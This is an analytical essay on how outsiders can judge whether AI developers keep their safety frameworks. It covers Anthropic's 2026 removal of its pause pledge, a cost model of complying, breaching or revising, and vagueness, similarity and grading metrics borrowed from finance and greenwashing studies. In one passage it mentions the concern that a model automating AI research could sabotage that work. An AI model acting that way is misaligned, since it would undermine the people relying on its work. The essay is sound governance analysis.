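Outsiders can also ask who will do the measuring. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI said the team remained. If the report was right, OpenAI broke up the team weeks before it had to decide whether Astra had reached the company's highest threshold, which would be a bad sign even if other staff took over the tests. But a reorganisation can look like a closure from outside, and while the facts are in dispute, the report should change the estimate very little.

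## What an open revision reveals about the old commitment

A developer can also rewrite a commitment before any model meets its condition, so nobody learns whether the developer would have kept it. Anthropic did this on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. Some critics concluded that the pledge had always been empty, but Anthropic's choice to rewrite it also supports the view that it had some force.

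The argument is that a company can quietly ignore an empty promise without consequence, but if it amends the promise in public, newspapers report the change and people who relied on the promise feel cheated. A company wouldn't accept those consequences if it could avoid them by ignoring the promise. So if it amends a promise openly, it must have expected that ignoring the promise would harm it too, and the promise must have constrained it.

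The problem is the word "empty". A company that never meant to keep a promise may still find it damaging to ignore, because other people are watching.

### Complying, breaching or revising

Suppose a model is about to cross a threshold and the developer would rather not apply the safeguards it promised. It can comply anyway, at cost C. It can breach the commitment silently and suffer damage D if someone finds out, which happens with probability p. Or it can revise the commitment openly and put up with the criticism, at cost R. A developer that looks only at these costs will choose the smallest of

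C, p × D, R

Let C be 8, D be 10 and R be 3. If the chance of discovery is 1 in 2, the developer loses 5 on average from a silent breach and 3 from revising, so it revises. If the chance is 1 in 10, it loses only 1 on average from a breach, so it breaches. It switches from breaching to revising when the chance of discovery, p, rises above R/D, or 0.3.

Intentions don't affect this calculation, so a developer that wrote the promise for publicity makes the same choice as one that meant it and later changed its mind. An open revision therefore shows only that the developer expected a breach to harm it by more than R. For that to be true, some audience had to be able to hold the company to the text by noticing a breach and penalizing the company.

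A revision can still be evidence of honesty if some developers dislike deceiving people. Suppose this dislike lowers their payoff from a silent breach by 4.

| Chance of discovery | Cost of complying | Cost of revising | Breach, indifferent developer | Breach, scrupulous developer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 9 | Both revise |
| 0.1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 | Only the scrupulous developer revises |

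When a violation would probably be discovered, outsiders can't tell the two developers apart. They learn most when a developer openly revises a rule it could have broken secretly.

A developer that cared about the safeguards themselves might not revise its commitment. If it counted giving them up as a further loss of 6, its total loss would be 9 from revising and 8 from complying, so it would comply. An open revision is therefore at best evidence that a developer is honest about its promises, not that it is committed to their purpose.

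### The pause pledge and its replacement

According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally wrote in its policy that its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was more exact. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first take interim measures, such as blocking certain answers. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

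By February 2026 ASL-3 was in place, so the detailed rule could no longer stop anything. The general pledge not to train or deploy more dangerous models without adequate safeguards remained, as did a promise to define those safeguards before training or deploying a model that needed them.

The old commitment also had an escape clause, which became broader over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

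Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Withdraw the model or pause training | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all comparable rivals have contained the risk |
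| Security against state-backed hackers | Required or expected at the highest thresholds | Recommended to the industry |
| ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse | Required | Still required |
| A model that can do a junior researcher's job | Anthropic must argue in writing that it has made the risks of misalignment acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Public reporting | Key materials on testing and release, with sensitive parts removed | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |

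Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could double the pace of AI progress if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It has replaced the unconditional pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that it grades itself against and does not treat as hard commitments.

### Anthropic's reasons

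Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had acted slowly and shifted their focus to competitiveness. And a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". It argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

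Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is a longer defence by the person who led the rewrite. He had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and he presents it as a way to fix a design fault, not a response to a sudden danger. He argues that a public goal drives a company when it is ambitious but achievable. He thinks resistance to jailbreaks was such a goal but the next level of security was not, so staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

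Karnofsky's account supports part of the revision argument. He cites the year of work in reply to people who say Anthropic can change its policy whenever it likes, and a company would hardly spend a year rewriting a text that nobody paid attention to. He also thinks the policy's main audience was inside the company. Most of its force, in his view, came from everyone there knowing that the leaders had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who endangered that goal met resistance.

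Karnofsky is less encouraging about the pause itself, since he does not believe that any leading developer would slow down much on its own because of such a policy. Williams and Freund also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would have paused. If they are right, complying was never the easiest option, and Anthropic's real choice was between breaking the pledge, invoking the escape clause and dropping the pledge openly. Williams and Freund preferred that it drop the pledge openly, because a company that relies on the escape clause has a reason to argue that its own contribution to the danger is small even when it isn't.

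Anthropic had left the safeguards for the higher levels largely undefined, so it could also have kept its pledge by filling the gap with standards it already met. Anthropic says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Readers can partly check this claim, since the standards are missing from version 2.2. Weak standards would have drawn some criticism, but probably less than dropping the pledge did. Passing up this option is therefore better evidence of Anthropic's honesty than the revision alone. But safety specialists, at least, would have noticed a standard that left out protection against state-backed hackers.

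### The charge of a broken promise

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky says it was a mistake to see it as a commitment the company could not back out of. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was such a commitment. He had also predicted that Anthropic would change its security requirements for the next level before it had to meet them, and he says employees dismissed the prediction.

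His prediction came true, but that does not show that the employees were lying, since they may have believed that the company would pause. Their assurances help explain why the pledge was hard to ignore. The more often staff told people to rely on it, the more damage a silent breach would have done, which in the model means a higher D.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, and had made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. He still thought it better to break them openly than silently, and much better than changing the policy just before a release. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, considered the old policy unworkable and thought that Anthropic should never have published it. He approved of dropping it but wanted people to hold the company to account for the broken promise.

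Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, went further and said the policy had been empty all along. A reader of the forum copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so in advance. The question is fair, but even a documented forecast would not show that the policy was empty, because a prediction that a company will abandon a promise comes true whether the promise was empty from the start or became too hard to keep. The classifiers that Anthropic built to meet ASL-3 are evidence that the policy as a whole was not empty from the start. They are much weaker evidence about the pledge to pause, which Anthropic never had to act on.

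### Other reasons to revise in the open

California's law on safety frameworks explains the rewrite less well than the dates suggest. A company might fear being taken to court under such a law for breaking a published promise, but Gallagher notes that Anthropic had put its legal duties in a separate, thinner document before the law took effect. Lawyers may still have worried about future shareholders. Anthropic sold shares to the public about nine months later, and a pledge it did not expect to keep would have been awkward to explain to those shareholders.

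New disclosure duties could have the same effect without any lawsuit. If a company expects to have to publish more about its models and safeguards, outsiders are more likely to discover a breach. In the example, raising the chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.5 is enough to turn a silent breach into an open revision, although the company has become no more honest. Anthropic's own rules also favor open revision. It commits to publishing each new version of its policy by the date it takes effect, so it can't amend the text in private without breaking another promise.

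Anthropic may also have revised the commitment because its own staff would have noticed a breach. Outsiders can't see whether its weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service, but its security engineers have a good idea. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and in February 2026 Anthropic added more channels for such reports and a way to ask informally about possible violations. The chance that staff would discover a breach was close to 1. This explanation fits best with Karnofsky's account, but it makes sincerity hard to infer from the revision, because a scrupulous company and an indifferent one would both revise if their own engineers were watching.

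A company may also want to lower expectations, in which case it partly benefits from the revision and R could be zero or less. The delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 looked like a voluntary sacrifice, but many people would have treated it as the least the company owed them if the pledge had still been in force. However, Anthropic drew hostile headlines in February and lost trust among people who had defended it. And if it had wanted only to lower expectations, it had little reason to add requirements two months later, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

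### Amendments just before a trigger

The date of an amendment helps distinguish these explanations. A developer that wants only the good publicity can be expected to keep its pledge until a model is about to make it burdensome, then drop it. Karnofsky expects this of companies that made such commitments to look good.

Revising early is not always a sign of good faith, though. Suppose an early revision does a developer 3 units of harm, while a last-minute one does 6 because it looks like an evasion. A developer that waits suffers the larger harm only if a model reaches the threshold, so revising early does less harm on average when the probability of that is above one half. An indifferent developer would therefore also revise early if it expected to reach the threshold soon. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the most burdensome thresholds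 within two years, and that he thought a last-minute change would send a much worse signal to other developers.

The February rewrite came before any of those thresholds applied, though not by much. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its newest model could do a junior researcher's job. But crossing that line would have required only a written argument and ASL-3 security, which the company already had, so the rewrite did not prevent a pause.

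Anthropic's amendment of May 2025 came much closer to a trigger. On 14 May, about a week before it activated ASL-3, the company changed a footnote on which thieves its security had to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still required protection against employees without such access, but the exclusion now covered the people best placed to steal the weights.

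In its changelog, Anthropic argued that ASL-3 did not need to protect against the few employees able to steal the model's weights, because they hardly changed the risk. It said the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without its filters, and a jailbreak that anyone could copy was more likely to cause this than theft was. For models that automate AI research, its main worry was sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on theft.

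The reasoning is plausible, but it has a gap. An employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone a model without filters, so one theft could have the same effect as a widely shared jailbreak. The argument also did not depend on any change that outsiders could see that spring. Anthropic had issued version 2.1 only six weeks earlier and left this part of the standard alone.

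It would be a remarkable coincidence if the amendment's date had nothing to do with the activation. About 87 weeks had passed since the first policy, so a change made at a random time would have had about a 1 in 87 chance of falling in the final week. But a company acting in good faith could easily have discovered the problem in May, because people read a rule most closely when they are about to apply it, and staff had disagreed about this one. Even so, the company could have kept the stricter standard, admitted that it did not yet meet it, and used the interim measures that its own policy allowed.

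In the model, the two revisions differ mainly in R, the developer's loss from revising openly. Anthropic described the May amendment in its public log as a "minor revision", and it attracted far less notice than the February 2026 rewrite. If R is 0.5 instead of 3, a developer will revise even when the chance of discovery is only 1 in 10, because the expected loss from a breach is then 1. So the footnote shows only that Anthropic preferred not to break the letter of its policy. The earlier February rewrite, which had a higher R, shows that the pledge mattered to people whose reaction the company had to consider.

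The same check applies to later changes. In version 3.0, one threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make or obtain and use novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic revised this threshold in version 3.3, in May 2026, to cover models that can substitute for scarce specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. The model must now do more, but the team it helps may be well resourced, so the threshold is not clearly higher. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the danger better. An outsider would want to know how close Anthropic's next model came to meeting the old threshold. However, Anthropic should be less tempted to move the threshold than it was in 2025, because crossing it no longer commits the company to a pause.

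### Keeping a practice without promising it

An organisation may drop a commitment without changing its conduct. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, studied the reverse of the usual gap between policy and practice. Desai argues that where outsiders can see a practice, an organisation may carry it out but avoid writing a formal policy on it, because a policy would raise expectations and make the practice harder to change or abandon later.

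Desai tested this on a national panel of US police agencies, looking at their policies on community policing, in which officers work with residents to prevent crime. Agencies that used the practice more were more likely to have a formal policy on it. This link was weaker where agencies faced competing pressures and needed more flexibility. Desai also expected powerful stakeholders to push agencies into adopting policies as the practice became more common, but found no support for this.

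AI developers also face competing pressures, so if Desai's result applies to them, the absence of a policy is weaker evidence about a developer's practice than it would be in an industry with fewer such pressures. But the comparison is loose, because Desai studied agencies that avoided policies, not ones that withdrew them, and withdrawing a pledge disappoints people who have already relied on it. Residents can also see officers on their streets, while much of what a developer does about safety is invisible to outsiders.

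In some respects, Anthropic seems to have behaved the same since February 2026 as before. The company kept its ASL-3 protections, and Williams and Freund stress that it lowered none of its safeguards. It never paused under the old pledge because the condition was never met, and nine months after dropping the pledge it delayed a training run. That one delay can't show that the written pledge made no difference, because the attack on Hugging Face had by then made the whole industry more cautious.

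The ASL-3 filters offer a better test because outsiders can partly observe them. Independent researchers can try to get past the filters on each new model and compare the effort it takes with the effort it took before the rewrite. If the filters grew weaker while rivals' filters did not, the old commitment had probably been keeping them strong. Outsiders cannot test the security of the weights this way and would have to rely on Anthropic's own reports.

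## Measuring vagueness and change in policy texts

Anyone can read a company's safety framework, unlike the details of how it secures its weights. Finance researchers have tried to judge how trustworthy companies are from their documents alone. Some measure how vague a company's promises are, and others measure how much its wording changes from year to year. They built these methods for annual reports, which thousands of companies publish.

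### Counting vague commitments

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, measured the vagueness of companies' climate promises. They used ClimateBERT, a language model they had trained on about two million paragraphs of climate news, research abstracts and company reports. People labelled sample paragraphs, and the model learned to apply the same labels to the rest.

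The model sorts each climate paragraph in two steps. A paragraph counts as a commitment if it sets a target for the future or reports an action the company has taken. A commitment is specific if it contains "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets", a definition that *Climate-Eval* (2025), a set of tests for climate language models, repeats. Any other commitment is non-specific. The index is then a simple fraction:

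cheap-talk index = non-specific commitment paragraphs ÷ all commitment paragraphs

The name comes from the economists' term, but the index measures only vagueness. A precise promise that nobody can check would still lower it.

Suppose an AI developer publishes a ten-paragraph safety policy.

| | What the paragraph contains | Commitment? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI could speed up medical research | No | |
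| 2 | A model could help someone make a weapon | No | |
| 3 | The company will test every model for weapons risks before release | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | It will apply suitable safeguards to dangerous models | Yes | No |
| 5 | It will limit access to model weights to 40 named staff | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | It may pause development where it thinks this necessary | Yes | No |
| 7 | A government report urges developers to use outside testers | No | |
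| 8 | It aims to work with outside experts | Yes | No |
| 9 | It will publish test results within 30 days of release | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | It will keep improving its approach | Yes | No |

Seven paragraphs are commitments and four of those are vague, so the index is 4/7, or 57 per cent. If the company deleted paragraph 6, the only one that mentions pausing, the index would improve to 3/6, or 50 per cent. If it kept paragraph 6 and added three precise but trivial promises, such as updating its web page every January, the index would fall to 4/10, or 40 per cent. The index treats all commitments as equally important, so a company can improve its score by being precise about things that don't matter.

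In current frameworks, OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level would probably count as specific because it names an action and a trigger, while Amazon's promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" would count as vague. But OpenAI left its Critical standard undefined, so it had almost as much freedom to decide when to resume development as Amazon's wording would have given it.

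### What the index went with

Bingler and her colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from the 1,500 companies in the MSCI World share index. In their regressions, the index was 4 to 6 percentage points lower at companies that Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors, had singled out for pressure. It was about 4 points higher at companies that publicly supported a set of voluntary guidelines on climate disclosure. Companies that had announced emissions targets for outside verification were no less vague than others.

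If the same held for AI developers, signing a voluntary statement such as the Seoul commitments would not indicate that a developer's promises are precise, while persistent questions from someone with influence might lead it to make more precise ones. But the investors mostly chose to target very large emitters, which may simply have more concrete projects to describe.

The index also rose after bad environmental news about a company. Its link with emissions is weaker than the presentation's summary suggests ("Cheap talkers increase emissions more"). Over the whole period, companies with a higher index did not increase their emissions faster. From 2017 to 2020 they did if the count included emissions by suppliers and customers. If it included only the companies' own operations and purchased energy, the link appeared in only one of two estimates.

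People also disagree about what is specific. In *Detecting Greenwashing*, Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 studies of automated methods and reported that the people who labelled the paragraphs for the index reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.17 on specificity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The classifier scored 77 per cent on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases, not much better than far simpler methods. Calamai and colleagues also found no collection of proven greenwashing cases for checking such tools.

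Errors of this size partly cancel out across thousands of reports, but they matter a great deal for a single framework. If a classifier mislabelled a quarter of vague commitments and a quarter of specific ones, a framework with 20 per cent vague commitments would score 35 per cent on average, and one with 60 per cent would score 55. If each framework had 40 commitments, chance would typically move either score by another 7 points.

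Researchers also couldn't apply ClimateBERT to AI safety frameworks without new labels for that subject. ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-commitment* warns that the commitment classifier may do badly on single sentences, and a single sentence in a safety framework often states an entire obligation.

Newer language models make a different mistake. *ESGPT* (2026) gave five of them, including GPT-5.1, a passage summarising a United Nations report on what the world must do to limit warming, and all five labelled it as a company's commitment. This is one example, but safety frameworks contain many similar passages. A classifier that mistook the industry-wide recommendations in version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework for the company's own plans would credit Anthropic with promises it had deliberately dropped.

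### Comparing successive versions

The second method ignores meaning altogether. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, compared the regular quarterly and annual filings of US companies with the same companies' earlier ones. They used several similarity measures. One of them, cosine similarity, counts how often each word occurs in the two documents:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

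Here aᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in the old version and bᵢ the number in the new one. Two documents with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. Another measure counts the insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into the other.

Cohen and colleagues found that changes to companies' filings predicted trouble. An investor who bought shares in companies that had barely changed their filings and bet against those that had changed them most would have earned a risk-adjusted return of up to 1.88 per cent a month. Changes also predicted later earnings, news and bankruptcies. Share prices did not react when the filings came out, so investors had apparently not noticed the changes.

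Changed wording was informative because companies normally reuse last year's text, which their lawyers have already approved. Rewriting it takes work and creates legal risk, so a company that changes it often has something new to disclose and a legal reason to disclose it.

AI developers have no such routine. They rewrite their frameworks as their models change, and a developer with an unchanged framework may have neglected it. An unchanged text is reassuring in a bank's annual report, but less so in a safety framework whose developer has replaced its models several times since writing it. There are also too few frameworks to establish how much change is normal.

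A similarity score also does not reflect how important the words are. Suppose a framework is 5,000 words long, and a researcher measures similarity by dividing the number of inserted and deleted words by the combined length of the two versions, then subtracting the result from 1.

| Revision | Words inserted or deleted | Similarity | Effect on the commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will pause" becomes "we may pause" | 2 | 0.9998 | The promise to pause disappears |
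| "Safeguards" becomes "protections" in 60 places | 120 | 0.988 | None |
| Ten new pages describe the risks | 4,000 | 0.71 | None |

The score ranks these revisions in the wrong order. Cosine similarity can miss even more because it ignores word order. "The board, not the chief executive, decides" and "the chief executive, not the board, decides" have a similarity of 1.

Some revisions have made the wording of safety frameworks vaguer. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cites a promise that a safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards). In the later version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind's framework once compared acceleration in AI research with "2020–2024 rates" and gave a doubling as an example. The next version refers only to "historical rates".

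Similarity scores are still useful for finding edits. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file with a different text but kept the same web address or version label. Two of these replacements changed a commitment. Any score below 1 would be a reason to reread the document.

### Coding each change

Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, also judged the direction of each change, which a similarity score can't do. The study covers every public version of twelve developers' frameworks that Zhu could retrieve and traces 710 commitments across twelve revisions. A change counts as material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Zhu ranks "must" and "will" as the strongest wording, followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may", and finally recommendations.

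Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as its changelog or announcement, would learn of each change. The table covers eight of the twelve revisions. The "not clearly announced" category includes changes that the account mentioned only as part of a broader group, without describing what changed or in which direction.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
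|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2026 version | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 version | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

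Zhu's main finding is that 75 per cent of changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. This excludes 173 new commitments. If those count as strengthening, just under half of all material changes were weakenings. Neither figure is clearly right, because a new commitment may be trivial, and Zhu's rules count a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening.

Meta claimed that its new framework was "more rigorous". The text offers some support for this, because Meta strengthened about as many old commitments as it weakened and added 57, but a count doesn't measure how demanding the new commitments are.

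The results for Anthropic weaken the argument that its February 2026 rewrite was honest because it was open. The company explained at length why it was dropping the pledge to pause, but did not mention 27 of the rewrite's 86 material changes, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published a redline (a marked-up copy) for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, its largest. Anyone could still compare the two versions, so Anthropic did not hide the changes, but it made them much easier to miss.

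Across the developers that published an account of their changes, 70 per cent of weakenings were not clearly announced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits Meyer and Rowan's concept of decoupling better than accidental omission, which should affect both kinds equally often. The difference appeared in seven of eight revisions, but it rests on only 54 strengthenings, and Zhu doesn't infer intent. Staff who write a changelog may describe the new features they are proud of and forget the clauses those features replaced.

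Claude models did much of the coding, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, although the results are not flattering to it. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 and agreed closely with the final codes on whether a change was material and on its direction, with an alpha of at least 0.92. Alpha was about 0.6 for whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements concerned partly announced changes. If these count as announced, the share of unannounced changes across all the accounts falls from 64 to 30 per cent.

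### Grading whole frameworks

Other researchers grade a framework's current text. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators. They suggested that graders could use surveys, audits or Delphi studies, in which experts revise their judgements over several rounds after seeing one another's. They gave sample grades only to show how the rubric works.

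Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get 54 per cent. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

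The researchers took their criteria from a risk management framework proposed by their own organisation, SaferAI, which draws on nuclear power, aviation and finance. A low score therefore partly measures how far a policy is from SaferAI's ideal. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. But they published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a developer or another grader can dispute any of them.

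Companies can also use published criteria to learn what to write. Stelling and colleagues suggest an improvement for every score, which helps a developer that wants a better grade as much as one that wants better rules. A developer could score three times the median by copying the best sentences from other frameworks, without changing its practices. Bingler and colleagues argue against simple keyword counts by citing research showing that companies already adjust their wording to suit the algorithms that process their reports. Gaming a model that judges whole paragraphs is harder, but developers of language models are unusually well equipped to do it.

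### Vagueness and unsettled science

A vague commitment may be more honest than a precise one. The link between test scores and catastrophe is so uncertain that a developer could be pretending to know more than it does if it set an exact numerical threshold. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic when the technical questions are open, even though it prevents outsiders from holding the developer to account.

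Scientific uncertainty can excuse vagueness about how much help with a weapon is too much, but not about who makes the decision, how soon the company will publish its results or whether an auditor will see them. The grades suggest that developers are often silent on these procedural matters. Combining the best score achieved on each governance criterion would give 75 per cent, but the median developer got 20. On risk analysis, where the science is least settled, the corresponding figures were 39 and 17. Seven of the twelve developers got zero for internal audit, a familiar practice in other industries. Some may have auditors they don't mention, but scientific uncertainty would not excuse that omission.

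Comparing versions over time should also help to separate honest uncertainty from evasion. A clause that was vague because the science was young should become more exact as research advances. Zhu found instead that numbers had repeatedly been dropped from thresholds. Google DeepMind may have dropped a doubling because it learned that this was the wrong measure, but it could have explained that, and its announcement described the new levels as "sharpened".

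A developer can also be precise about what it doesn't yet know. It might write that it can't define a safeguard today, name the person who will define it, and promise to publish the definition before training a model that needs it. Anthropic's old policy included a promise of this sort for its higher safety levels, so outsiders had a deadline to watch even though the standard was undefined. A sentence such as "we will develop suitable safeguards over time" also leaves the standard undefined but sets no deadline.

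## Comparing claims with conduct when outcomes are not measured

A framework's text can't show whether its adoption was symbolic, so greenwashing researchers also use an outcome measure that the company doesn't write.

Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied companies that publish accurate environmental figures but choose the flattering ones. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou published the final version in 2016. The study covered 4,750 public companies with headquarters in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. Trucost, a firm that sells environmental data, had listed the pollutants and resources that mattered in each company's industries. It had also recorded which of these the company published figures for and estimated how much damage each one did. The score is a subtraction:

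selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of total damage those indicators cause

In their example, a railway company has 27 relevant pollutants and publishes figures for 22, or 81 per cent. If those 22 cause only 51 per cent of its damage, its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30, because it left out some of the worst ones. A cement maker that published only its greenhouse gas emissions would score below zero, because it would leave out most of its pollutants but include the most damaging ones. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything.

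Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. A company one standard deviation worse on damage scored about 0.10 lower on the selective disclosure measure, a little under half a standard deviation. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to campaigners watching heavy polluters, which makes misleading reports risky. In support, they found the link was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per head and in countries with stronger civil liberties. Neither factor lowered selective disclosure across companies in general.

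They also reported that companies without a foreign stock exchange listing disclosed selectively "nearly twice as much" as those with one. The estimated scores were −0.051 and −0.106, respectively. Both are negative, so the average company in each group tended to publish its more damaging impacts. "Twice as much" therefore has no clear meaning here. The scores differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

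Trucost estimated the damage by estimating each company's emissions from its revenue in each industry, then multiplying the tonnes by a price, such as $31 for a tonne of greenhouse gas. On that description, a clean steelmaker and a dirty one with the same sales would get much the same figure. But neither could change its figure by writing a better report, which the method requires.

Another approach scores companies' green talk and green action separately and treats the difference as greenwashing. Among just over 100 leading Canadian companies in visibly polluting industries, those that talked more than they acted did worse financially, while action by itself neither helped nor hurt. Struggling companies may favor talk because it costs less than action, so the result doesn't show that anyone punished them for greenwashing. The method also needs a record of what each company did, separate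 from what it promised.

Suppose someone applied Marquis and Toffel's formula to an AI developer that publishes test results for eight of ten relevant dangers. If the two missing dangers account for 10 per cent of the total risk, the score is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, and the developer looks open. If they account for 70 per cent, the score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the developer looks evasive. There are no agreed figures for these risks, so two reasonable people could reach opposite verdicts on the same report.

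### Share buybacks after 2004

When companies have to report their conduct, researchers don't always need to measure outcomes. Since 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required American companies with buyback programmes to disclose in their quarterly filings how many shares they bought each month, the average price they paid and how many more they may buy under the programme.

*The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2007) followed 365 repurchase programmes announced in 2004 for 20 months and compared them with programmes from 1981 to 1990 covered by an earlier study.

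| After about 20 months | Announced 1981–1990 | Announced 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the target bought | 62.6% | 80.3% |
| Companies that bought the whole target | 41% | 60% |
| Companies that bought 1 per cent of the target or less | 11% | 2.5% |

LeCompte concluded in *Increased Reliability for Buyback Announcements?* that investors could now rely more on the announcements. The average target was about 7 per cent of outstanding shares, much as before, so companies had not simply set themselves easier targets. The rule did not require companies to buy shares. Simkovic compared it to making poker players show their cards after each hand, which still allows bluffing but lets the others learn who bluffs. He admitted that he did not know exactly how the rule worked.

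The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The older figures come from a period that ended 14 years before the new one began, and they are based on monthly falls in the number of shares outstanding. That method misses purchases when a company issues shares to its employees in the same month. Simkovic answered that a study of programmes from 1985 to 1995 still found lower completion, even though its method tended to overstate purchases.

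He also left out 91 announcements from 2004 because the companies' filings were missing or lacked the required figures. If all 91 companies had bought nothing, the average for 2004 would have been about 64 per cent, and nearly all the improvement would disappear. That assumption is extreme, since some of them had probably merged or left the stock market, but a disclosure rule matters most for the companies that don't report.

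An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to report, after each release, which of their commitments applied and what they did about each one. Developers already publish some of this, but they choose what to include. Scoring would also be harder than for buybacks, where a company announces a number and then buys identical shares, because many safety commitments contain nothing to count.

### Why AI safety has no emissions figure

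Most of the harms that frameworks address are rare and severe, so their absence is weak evidence of how careful a developer is. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 95 per cent with the safeguard and about 90 per cent without it. Ten years without one therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, enough to raise the estimated probability that the developer has the safeguard from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent.

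Regulators of medical devices are better placed, because faulty devices injure people often enough for the injuries to be counted. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of reported injuries and can order recalls. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to developers' voluntary commitments, and rated the FDA's accountability as strong.

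Developers also have good reason to keep some safeguards secret, and they design many of their own tests. If one developer reports that its model failed to complete an attack on a simulated network, and another reports that its model succeeded on a different network, the results don't show which model is more dangerous.

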